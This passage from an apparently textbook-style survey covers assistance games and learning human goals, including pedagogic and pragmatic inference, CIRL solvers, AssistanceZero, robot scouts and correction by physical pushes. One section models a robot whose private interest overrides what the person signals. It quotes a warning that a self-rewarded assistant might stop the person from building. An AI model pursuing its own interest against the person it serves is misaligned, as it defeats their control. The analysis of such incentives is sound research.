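In the paperclip game, only the person has to think about teaching, since the robot's replies are the same whether or not it expects the person to teach. In other tasks, the robot also has to expect teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets actions with that in mind. It calls a robot literal if it assumes people act as if they were alone.

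Their model adapts noisily rational choice:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ))

Here β is the rationality coefficient and b is the robot's current belief about the goal. Q is the team's expected total reward if the person takes action a, including the effect of what the robot learns on its later actions. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the correct interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the model backwards from the end of the task, finding at each step a rule for the person's choices and a rule for the robot's interpretations that are consistent with each other.

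One test of the model used a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. At one point the person waits. A literal robot doesn't infer from this that it is making the wrong dish. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the person must want soup.

With four possible recipes, the team's chance of cooking the right one was as follows.

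| The person's rationality, β | Person acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These calculations assume that the person knows how the robot interprets their actions. Real partners might settle on a different convention, or on none. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue for red is just as stable if both partners expect it. People tend to converge on whichever convention stands out, and the model doesn't explain how.

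### Making the calculation cheaper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that an assistance game can be solved as a partially observable Markov decision process, but the computation grew very quickly. Their method imagines a coordinator who chooses the robot's action together with a complete rule for the person, stating what the person would do under every possible goal. With A_H actions for the person, A_R for the robot and Θ possible goals, the number of choices at each step is

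|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

If each partner has three actions, two recipes give 27 choices and six recipes give 2,187.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the exponential term. The person knows the goal, and the planning program has the robot's response to each of the person's actions, so it can calculate the person's best action under each goal directly, without searching through every possible rule. It then has to compare only the robot's three actions. With three recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational, provided their choices depend on how good each action is for the team.

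In solutions to some larger games, the person teaches the robot in unexpected ways. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, both of which need bread and meat. The person's best policy is to prepare tomatoes if they want soup and to do nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if they were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that they have no use for tomatoes, whereas preparing bread might confuse it.

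Lazarski and Fisac have since found games that need hardly any planning. Their paper *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

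A person who wants A must build at the side. One who wants B and ignores the robot is equally likely to build at the side or on top. If the robot's prior probability for A is p, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises it to

2p / (1 + p)

If p is below one third, the result stays below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes shape B. Starting on top also leads to B, so a person who wants A cannot get it. Assuming the person is more rational does not help, because a perfectly rational person who wants B might also build at the side.

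A pedagogic person who wants B places a block on top. Placing it at the side would be just as good for building B, but it could also signal A, and the robot might respond badly to the ambiguity. A pragmatic robot can therefore infer A from a block at the side. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot is certain of the goal after one block, and the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

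Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signalling action and sending the signal doesn't reduce the reward. For such games, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each partner. The paperclip game is not action-separable, because three actions cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ, and the person with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 of reward by sending the right signal.

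### If the robot expects a teacher and does not have one

A pragmatic robot can go badly wrong with a person who isn't teaching. Suppose that shape A has a prior probability of 10 percent. The chances of building the right shape are then:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 90% | 55% |
| Pedagogic person | 90% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, which is right nine times out of ten. The pragmatic robot builds A whenever it sees a block at the side, but half of the people who want B and act as if they were alone also put their block there.

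*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that the same order holds in every game with a common payoff. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who acts as if alone. A person who acts as if alone does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for that person, so the pairing with a pragmatic robot ranks last. A designer who doesn't know how people will behave therefore risks less with a literal robot, if risk is measured by how well the pair does when the robot's assumption about the person is wrong.

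Milli and Dragan also tried both robots on routes that 60 people had drawn through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. Even with the second group, the literal robot inferred the tile values slightly more accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant. The second group taught inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of them better, whereas the literal model fit 90 percent of the first group better. This inconsistency explained only part of the result, and giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse for inferring their goals.

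Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game, someone who knows the robot's rule can get either shape from a pragmatic robot, but can never get A from the literal one. This helps people who work with the same robot long enough to learn its rule. For a first-time user, the 55 percent matters more. In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that people do teach robots, but they called the study very preliminary. Yuan and colleagues later tested teaching-aware learning more fully, with robot scouts and a human commander.

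### An assistant with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person and a software assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person sees the blueprint. The team gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

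A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failure to having to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy signal. They separated the two problems in a program that extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. The program trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible action sequences, using those predictions in place of the unknown goal.

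Training the program also required simulated people. Models that simply maximised reward, including one that approximates noisily rational choice, were poor substitutes for real people. The noisily rational model finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real participants finished 42 percent. Assistants trained with these models also performed worst when paired with other simulated people. The best model combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions, and it finished 44 percent in the same time. Because the recordings include whatever teaching the players did, the assistant does not have to assume that people are literal or pedagogic.

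With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 percent and saved only four actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 participants, who each built the same house five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, in varying order, they built alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant averaged 1.7, the new one 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant learned from corrections, so when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

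The study is small, and its blueprint removes much of the difficulty of learning a partner's goal, because participants knew exactly what to build and their goal never changed. But the experiment answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy examples.

### Learning a convention by working together

So far, a designer or a training program has worked out the robot's policy before the robot meets its partner. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether two partners can learn to work well together from experience alone. In each round the person has a new preference and acts, the robot sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each partner, there are 10²⁰ ways to pair a rule for the person with a rule for the robot.

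They give the first efficient learning methods for this problem with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward from the best fixed pair of rules. The calculation is manageable because each extra signal that the robot can respond to is worth less when it already responds to many. The person should change their way of signalling only rarely, and the robot should adapt quickly when they do.

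No efficient method can guarantee more than 63 percent unless RP equals NP, and most researchers believe these two classes of computing problem are different. The partners approach the guaranteed level faster if they agree in advance on a code in which a series of the person's actions announces a new rule. Halving the shortfall from that level then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with roughly 16 times as many without a code.

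The guarantee also assumes that the robot sees the reward after every round. A kitchen robot would have to be told, or judge correctly, how well it had just served its partner. The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the robot does, so it doesn't cover the changes in trust and comfort that Tsoi and colleagues describe.

### A robot with its own interest in paperclips

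All of these results assume a common payoff. What happens without one can be seen by changing the paperclip game slightly. The calculation that follows is a new extension of the example and does not appear in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. Give the robot a private interest in paperclips, with weight L, and leave the remaining weight on the person's reward:

R_robot = (1 − L) × (θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples) + L × paperclips

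The person doesn't know about L and keeps the same signalling rule. After one of each, the robot still estimates θ at 0.5. It values its two main options as follows:

50 of each: (1 − L) × 50 + L × 50 = 50

90 paperclips: (1 − L) × 45 + L × 90 = 45 + 45L

The second is larger once L exceeds 1/9. Above that value, a person who makes one of each to ask for a balanced supply gets 90 paperclips, even though the robot interprets the signal correctly. If θ is 0.46, the total is worth 42.4 to them instead of 51, and they would have done better to make two staples, for 49.7.

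If the person finds out, one of each is worth 1 + 90θ to them, which is never better than both of the other choices. They no longer have a reason to choose it, so the team loses the signal for a balanced supply, and a person with θ = 0.5 gets 46 instead of 51. A greater private interest does more damage. If the person keeps to the original rule and L is above about 0.43, the robot makes 90 paperclips even after two staples, so the person's choice has no effect on what the robot makes.

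Because the robot has only three options, a private interest below 1/9 does not change which one is best. Small conflicts can matter more in other games. Suppose two partners each choose a quality level from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two levels, and whoever chose it gets 4 extra points, or 2 each if they tie. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4 points, but each partner gains by going one level below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose zero.

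Without a common payoff, several of the guarantees no longer hold:

- **A single best solution.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest total reward. If the partners have different rewards, a pair that is best for one may not be best for the other.
- **Cheaper planning.** Malik and colleagues' program works out the person's best action from the same table of values that it uses for the robot. With different rewards it would need two tables, and the proof that its answer is optimal would no longer apply.
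- **The ranking of literal and pragmatic robots.** Each step of Milli and Dragan's proof compares a single payoff that belongs to both partners.
- **Equilibrium after one action.** Lazarski and Fisac show that their solution earns the most any team could earn. It follows that neither partner can gain by deviating, but only because they share the reward.
- **The 63 percent guarantee.** Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by the common reward, so their result says nothing about how partners with different rewards would fare.

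A robot with a private interest can still use Bayes' rule to learn θ, but the person may no longer want to reveal it.

Defenders of the model answer that L should be zero by design, since a robot, unlike an employee, has no desires of its own. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the common payoff a design principle. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, so on this view a robot with its own preference for paperclips is badly designed. The machine should pursue human preferences while being uncertain what they are. This uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept being corrected or switched off.

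This is a persuasive standard for designers, but a less reliable description of the robots they will build, because an ordinary engineering decision can give a robot a private interest. When their standard method failed, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that it is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

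L may also represent the wishes of a third party, such as an employer who sells paperclips. Removing L from the robot's objective then means siding against that third party. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the model to groups of people with competing goals, but a robot would need a rule for weighing one person's reward against another's.

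## Robot scouts that infer a commander's priorities from yes and no

In the paperclip game, the person shows the robot what they want by doing part of the work, which isn't possible when someone sends robots into a place too dangerous to enter. Yuan and colleagues studied this situation with the Scout Exploration Game, a 2022 online game in which a human commander directs three simulated robot scouts and can answer their proposals only with yes or no.

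The scouts must find a safe route across a 20-by-20 map, from their base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. At first they can see only the tiles near them. They can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring more of the map and collecting gold. The commander knows the weight of each goal, and the four weights add up to 100 percent. The scouts have no aims of their own. They know the goals but not the weights, so they start by assigning 25 percent to each.

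One round of the game goes as follows:

1. The scouts examine the tiles near them and update their shared map.
2. They look for the plan with the highest expected score, which is a weighted sum of its progress on the four goals.
3. Each scout proposes its part of the plan as a path on the map. In some versions of the game, an explanation comes with it.
4. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three paths, which makes eight possible answers.
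5. The scouts use the answer to revise their weights.
6. A scout with an accepted path follows it unless something unexpected blocks the way. The others plan again with the new weights and set off without asking.

The scouts may ask only once per round. Otherwise a commander could keep rejecting paths until the right one came up, which would amount to steering the scouts directly.

### What an answer implies

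The scouts interpret each answer both literally and pragmatically. The literal interpretation uses noisily rational choice, so a commander is more likely to accept a path the more it adds to the score:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ × V_with) / (exp(β₁ × V_with) + exp(β₁ × V_without))

Using the commander's weights, V_with is the score of plans that include the path, and V_without is the score of plans that leave it out. The rationality coefficient here is β₁.

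The pragmatic interpretation assumes that the commander also thinks about what the scouts will learn. For each possible answer, the scouts work out how the literal interpretation would change their weights. They then assume that the commander favours answers that bring those weights close to the true ones:

P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × (distance from the true weights after that answer)²)

An answer is therefore informative partly because of the other answers the commander could have given.

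A simplified case with one path and two goals shows the difference. The commander's weights are either 0.8 for gold and 0.2 for time, or the reverse, and the scouts consider both equally likely. One scout proposes a detour that gains 3 points of gold and loses 1 point of time. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, and with distance measured by the weight on gold, the chances of a yes are:

| Commander's weights | Value of the detour | If the commander judges only the detour | If the commander chooses the answer to teach |
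|---|---|---|---|
| Gold 0.8, time 0.2 | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Gold 0.2, time 0.8 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 | 45% | 18% |

Taken literally, a yes is weak evidence that gold comes first, raising the probability only from 50 to 67 percent, because a commander who puts time first hardly minds the detour. But if that commander wants to teach the scouts, they would usually reject even a nearly harmless detour. A yes would raise the scouts' average weight for gold to 0.60, while a no would lower it to 0.29, much closer to the commander's true weight of 0.20. The scouts multiply the literal and pragmatic probabilities, so a yes raises the probability that gold comes first to 91 percent. If the commander was judging only the detour, 67 percent was the right figure and the scouts are overconfident, like the pragmatic robot in the block-building game.

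The scouts in the experiment did not compare a list of candidates. They kept a single set of weights and adjusted it after each answer:

new weights = old weights + ηg + 2β₂η²(g − ḡ)

Here g is the change that the literal interpretation calls for, η sets the step size, and ḡ is the average change over all eight possible answers, weighted by their pragmatic probabilities. The last term moves the weights further when the actual answer points in a different direction from the alternatives. The scouts don't know the true weights needed to calculate the pragmatic probabilities, so they use the weights they would have after the literal step.

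This rule adapts a method from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), in which a teacher picks one example at a time from a random batch. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a learner improves faster if it considers why the teacher chose an example than if it treats the example as a random draw. They also reported an advantage with human teachers, which Milli and Dragan had not found in their experiment with routes through coloured tiles.

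### Which paths to propose

The scouts always propose the plan that looks best under their current weights. The path that would teach them most is usually the one they are least sure about, and Yuan and colleagues worried that proposing it would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing their current best plan also lets the commander see when the scouts have the wrong priorities, for example if all three paths avoid suspicious devices when the commander cares most about bombs.

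This policy has a cost, which Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, examine for software assistants that suggest changes to a plan or design. In their model, a person may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to judge:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty)))

The gain is how much the person would value the change, ρ is how strongly difficulty puts them off, and κ is how decisively they respond. Difficulty grows with the distance between the current plan and the proposed one. Suppose the gain equals the distance, the difficulty equals its square, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. At a distance of 2, the person is equally likely to accept or reject. The assistant learns most about ρ from a proposal at a distance of about 3, which the person accepts only about 17 percent of the time. An assistant that makes only safe proposals is therefore slow to find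 out what a person can evaluate. In simulations with no human participants, when difficulty was the main obstacle, a planner that considered what it would learn from each answer did better than planners that did not.

The scouts' model has no term for difficulty, so if a commander rejects a path because its purpose is unclear, the scouts treat the rejection as evidence about the weights.

### What explanations changed

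Yuan and colleagues tested the scouts with 135 university students, who acted as commanders in three groups of 45. The group without explanations saw only a plain description of each path, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." Brief explanations added the path's main benefit, for instance that it was in the top 1 percent for saving time. Full explanations also gave the path's costs and showed how the scouts' weights had changed. Each commander randomly received one of seven sets of weights, most of which had one dominant goal. All three groups used the same planning and learning software. Commanders gave feedback in about 16 rounds on average.

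| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rank correlation between the scouts' weights and the true weights | About 0.2 | About 0.4 | About 0.5 |
| When commanders' estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement during the game | Three-quarters of the way through | Halfway through |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of goals in the same order:

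τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 mean that the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 percent of the pairs in the right order. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the scouts learned something in every group. They learned more with either kind of explanation than with none, but brief and full explanations did not differ significantly on this measure.

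To test the commanders' understanding, the researchers regularly asked them to estimate the scouts' current weights with sliders. Full explanations did improve these estimates. From the halfway point on, commanders who received them were more accurate than either of the other groups. Commanders without explanations were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start, so watching the scouts' proposals had not taught them what the scouts were trying to do.

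*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, a Beijing research institute involved in the study, reports that the robots aligned with the user a quarter of the way through the game and that users perceived the robots' values accurately about halfway through. These figures mark when the estimates stopped improving, which does not mean they were accurate. The halfway figure applies only to the group that received full explanations.

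Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Commanders rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm, and the groups gave similar answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so commanders had little reason to distrust them. The result may not apply to a robot whose advice a person can refuse, as in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

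After removing students who failed attention checks, the researchers had 148 participants. They then excluded 13 more whose alignment results were outliers. The analysis calls for some caution because these 13 exclusions depended on the outcome under study.

### Why the same learning rule did better

The learning rule only turns answers into weights, so the explanations must have improved the answers. Without an explanation, a commander who sees a blue line on a half-hidden map has to guess whether the scout is after gold or taking a short cut. Suppose that half the time the commander can't tell what the gold detour is for and answers at random. A commander who puts gold first then accepts the detour 70 percent of the time instead of 90, and one who puts time first accepts it about 48 percent of the time instead of 45. A yes should then raise the probability that gold comes first to only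 60 percent, but the scouts' rule ignores the confusion and raises it to 67 percent on the literal interpretation alone.

There is less evidence that explanations also made commanders better teachers, although choosing the most helpful answer requires some idea of what the scouts currently believe. Commanders with full explanations knew more about the scouts' weights than those with brief ones, but their scouts did not learn significantly better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have been too busy with the map and the messages to use the extra detail. Alternatively, with only eight possible answers, a rough understanding may have been enough to find the best one. A single sentence about each path's purpose seems to have provided most of the benefit, and the full version took ten minutes longer. The experiment can't show how much the pragmatic interpretation contributed,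 because no group played with scouts that used only the literal one.

The commanders had an easier job than most real commanders would, because they received their priorities as percentages and could see them on the screen during the game. The scouts therefore had to infer numbers that somebody had already written down, whereas a real commander may never have decided how much delay a bomb inspection is worth. The priorities were also not the students' own, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when they have something to lose. Because the feedback was coarse, a commander who rejected a path that was slow and missed the gold had no way to indicate which fault mattered. The researchers left it to future work to determine whether better alignment led to better missions.

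### Understanding a robot and teaching it

Full explanations gave commanders a better understanding of the scouts than brief ones did, but did not make them significantly better teachers. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) found the reverse in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, where feedback improved people's teaching but not their sense of understanding. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned from what the tokens shared, such as their colour, or from how they differed. Participants also typed what they meant to teach. For one group, a program used a language model to compare this intention with what the robot had learned, then told participants how well the two matched. Another group found out only whether the robot had learned anything, and a control group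 received neither kind of feedback.

Participants who received feedback that took account of their intentions taught the robot 80.9 percent of what it needed to know, compared with 73.4 percent for those who received simple feedback and 68.3 percent for those who received none. Simple feedback probably helped less because it can reward a mistake. Someone who wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens would get a positive signal, since the robot has learned something. The advantage over simple feedback only just passed a one-sided significance test. When asked whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, the participants who taught it the most averaged 2.06 on a five-point scale, slightly below the other groups.

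*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a person can know what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the person. The simulated person estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions while the two choose ingredients for a dish. A nearly perfectly rational person (β = 10) reached a stable estimate after about 80 steps, compared with 140 for a less rational one (β = 5). Yet the robot ended up less confident of the true goal with the more rational person. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that highly rational people choose fewer actions that the robot can learn from.

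People can also be wrong about whether their feedback had any effect. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 74 to 90 gave spoken commands to a robot that scratched their arm, fed them applesauce or wiped their forearm with a cloth. One version changed its movements and replied, either confirming the change or asking what the person meant. Another changed its movements silently, and a third paused and then carried on as before. The replies made the robot seem more responsive and its changes easier to notice. All the participants preferred the version that replied, but they rated success and control no higher than with the silent version.

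Participants noticed when the third version ignored requests to move the scratching tool. But with the cloth, where the right pressure is a matter of taste, they rated the unresponsive robot about as successful as the responsive one, and some said they had felt the pressure change. If a robot took their satisfaction as approval of its settings, it would be learning from feedback on an adjustment it had never made.

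An explanation can also help the robot interpret what the person does next. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The robot looks for such features, names one ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations.

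Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions: after hearing such an explanation, after watching the robot's current attempt, and with no guidance. The researchers ensured that the explanation always named the right feature. The learned objective improved only after explanations, by about 2 percent of the range between the worst and best paths, and worsened by nearly as much in the other two conditions. Much of the gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Because it had directed the person's attention to the laptop, it could treat the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the laptop. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, the demonstrations that followed explanations also made the objective worse. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

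Explanations could help with the scouts only by changing the commander's answers, but with the arm they also gave the robot a reason to change how it learned. Participants did not find teaching any less work after an explanation. Five preferred the explanation, and five preferred to watch the robot's attempt and correct it.

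## A robot arm corrected by hand

A person who sees a robot arm carrying a mug too high above a table can correct it by pushing the arm down, without having to describe the mistake. Robots most often respond to such a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way, which keeps the person safe, but it returns to its planned path when they let go, so they have to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

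In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that this response wastes information. The planned path is the best one under the robot's current objective, so if a person pushes the arm to change that path, the objective is probably wrong, and the push is evidence of how. Their robot revises its objective during the task and plans a new path for the rest of it. It still follows the new path with impedance control, so the arm remains safe to push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method further in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021).

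### From a push to new weights

The method assumes that the person values a path by its features and dislikes having to push:

R = θ · Φ(path) − λ × (effort)²

Φ lists the total of each feature along the path, θ lists the person's weights, and θ · Φ is the weighted sum. The constant λ sets how much the person minds the effort.

A push touches the arm at only one moment, so the robot first estimates the whole path that the person had in mind. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push, moving neighbouring points along with the pushed one and keeping the start and end fixed. It then applies noisily rational choice to the bent path, with an approximation that avoids summing over every other path the person could have wanted:

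P(corrected path | θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − λ × (size of the change)²)

The robot's prior is a bell curve centred on its current weights, θ₀, with variance α. Multiplying the two and taking the logarithm leaves a quantity to maximise. The effort term drops out because it does not depend on θ:

θ · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α

The first part favours weights that make the corrected path look much better than the planned one. The second part penalises weights far from the current ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

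θ_new = θ₀ + α × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Each weight therefore shifts in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. Suppose α is 1 and a robot scores paths by how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
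| Closeness to the table | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The robot now carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip, and it would also do so over a second table. With α at 0.5, both weights would have moved half as far. But the robot has also learned that keeping the cup upright matters less, which the person did not mean to teach it. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a variant that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In this example, the variant still raises the weight on closeness to 0.3 but leaves the weight on uprightness at 0.5.

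The update keeps only a single best guess of the weights, because tracking every possibility is too slow for a moving arm. This seems to worsen the results only slightly. In a simulation simple enough for a fuller calculation, the path fell short of the best possible path by 0.62 with the quick update and 0.55 with the fuller calculation, on a normalised scale.

### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds. The robot tilted the cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each time, its objective included the relevant feature but gave it the wrong weight. Participants saw the intended path and tried to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. They worked with both the learning robot and one that used impedance control alone.

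With the learning robot, participants pushed with less total force and for less time, and the relevant feature stayed closer to its target (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, their average rating rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood them and from 1.8 to 4.8 for the robot as a collaborator. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict. One participant said it seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

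Part of this advantage could come from changing the path, even if the robot doesn't learn an objective. Losey and colleagues examined this in a simulation where a person guides the cup around a laptop. A robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections than one that also updated its weights. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop on its own because it replanned the whole path instead of repairing it piece by piece.

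They then compared updating every weight with updating one at a time, in a study with 12 people. The one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, it also ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it handled the angle better but the height worse. Neither version significantly reduced how hard or how long people pushed.

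The researchers chose the target paths in both studies, so the results show that a robot can recover an objective from people's pushes when the people know the objective and the robot has the right features. The results provide less evidence about someone at home who has only a vague sense that the cup is in the wrong place.

### A push to protect a laptop

Suppose now that the robot has features for closeness to the table and uprightness but none for laptops. Such omissions are common in hand-written objectives. The person pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop, and the arm sinks a little as it moves. Closeness to the table rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the update raises that feature's weight from 0 to 0.1. The robot continues over the laptop, slightly lower than before. Three such pushes would bring the weight to 0.3, as if the person had asked for a lower cup.

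Updating one weight at a time does not prevent this, because closeness is the known feature that changed most. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights does not prevent it either, because every objective the robot compares would leave out the laptop. A robot that cannot represent the reason for a correction may also misjudge whether to obey an order.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe the same error in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using the example of a person who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table. In pushes recorded from 12 people, corrections meant for a feature the robot lacked also changed the features it had by amounts too large to ignore.

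However, the push itself contains a clue. Someone who only wanted a lower cup would have pushed straight down. The robot can calculate the weakest push that would have produced the same change in its known features and compare it with the actual one:

β = k / (2λ × (|actual push|² − |weakest sufficient push|²))

Here β is the rationality coefficient from noisily rational choice, and k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push. Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot estimates it from each push and uses it as a measure of confidence that its features explain the push. Take a simple case with two directions, λ = 1 and force in newtons:

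| Push | Weakest push with the same effect on height | β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sideways, 10 down | 10 down | 2 / (2 × (104 − 100)) = 0.25 |
| 10 sideways, 2 down | 2 down | 2 / (2 × (104 − 4)) = 0.01 |

Both pushes are equally strong, but the robot's confidence is 25 times lower for the second because most of that push's force had no effect the robot can measure.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, convert this confidence into a probability, q, that the push concerns something the robot knows about. To do so, they use recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. The update then becomes

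θ_new = θ₀ + α × q × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

If q is 0.1, the push to protect the laptop raises the weight on closeness by only 0.01. If q is 1, the robot learns as before, and if q is 0, it ignores the push. In the full version, q also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

Twelve people tested this rule against the original one by correcting a cup that was too high or badly tilted. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule kept the path significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules performed about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better or finished the task more as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that disregards a push still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

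The measure can also fail. In another test, 12 people guided the arm by hand from start to finish. The robot had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, for which it had no feature, it had low confidence in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly became confident that the person was avoiding the laptop.

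The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup near the table. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the best path dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated a single demonstration as unreliable even though it had the right feature. It identified the feature only after seeing all 12 demonstrations. Giving a robot more features makes false confidence more likely, because any single push will probably fit one of them. As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues suggest more, and more varied, input from people.

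### Teaching the missing feature

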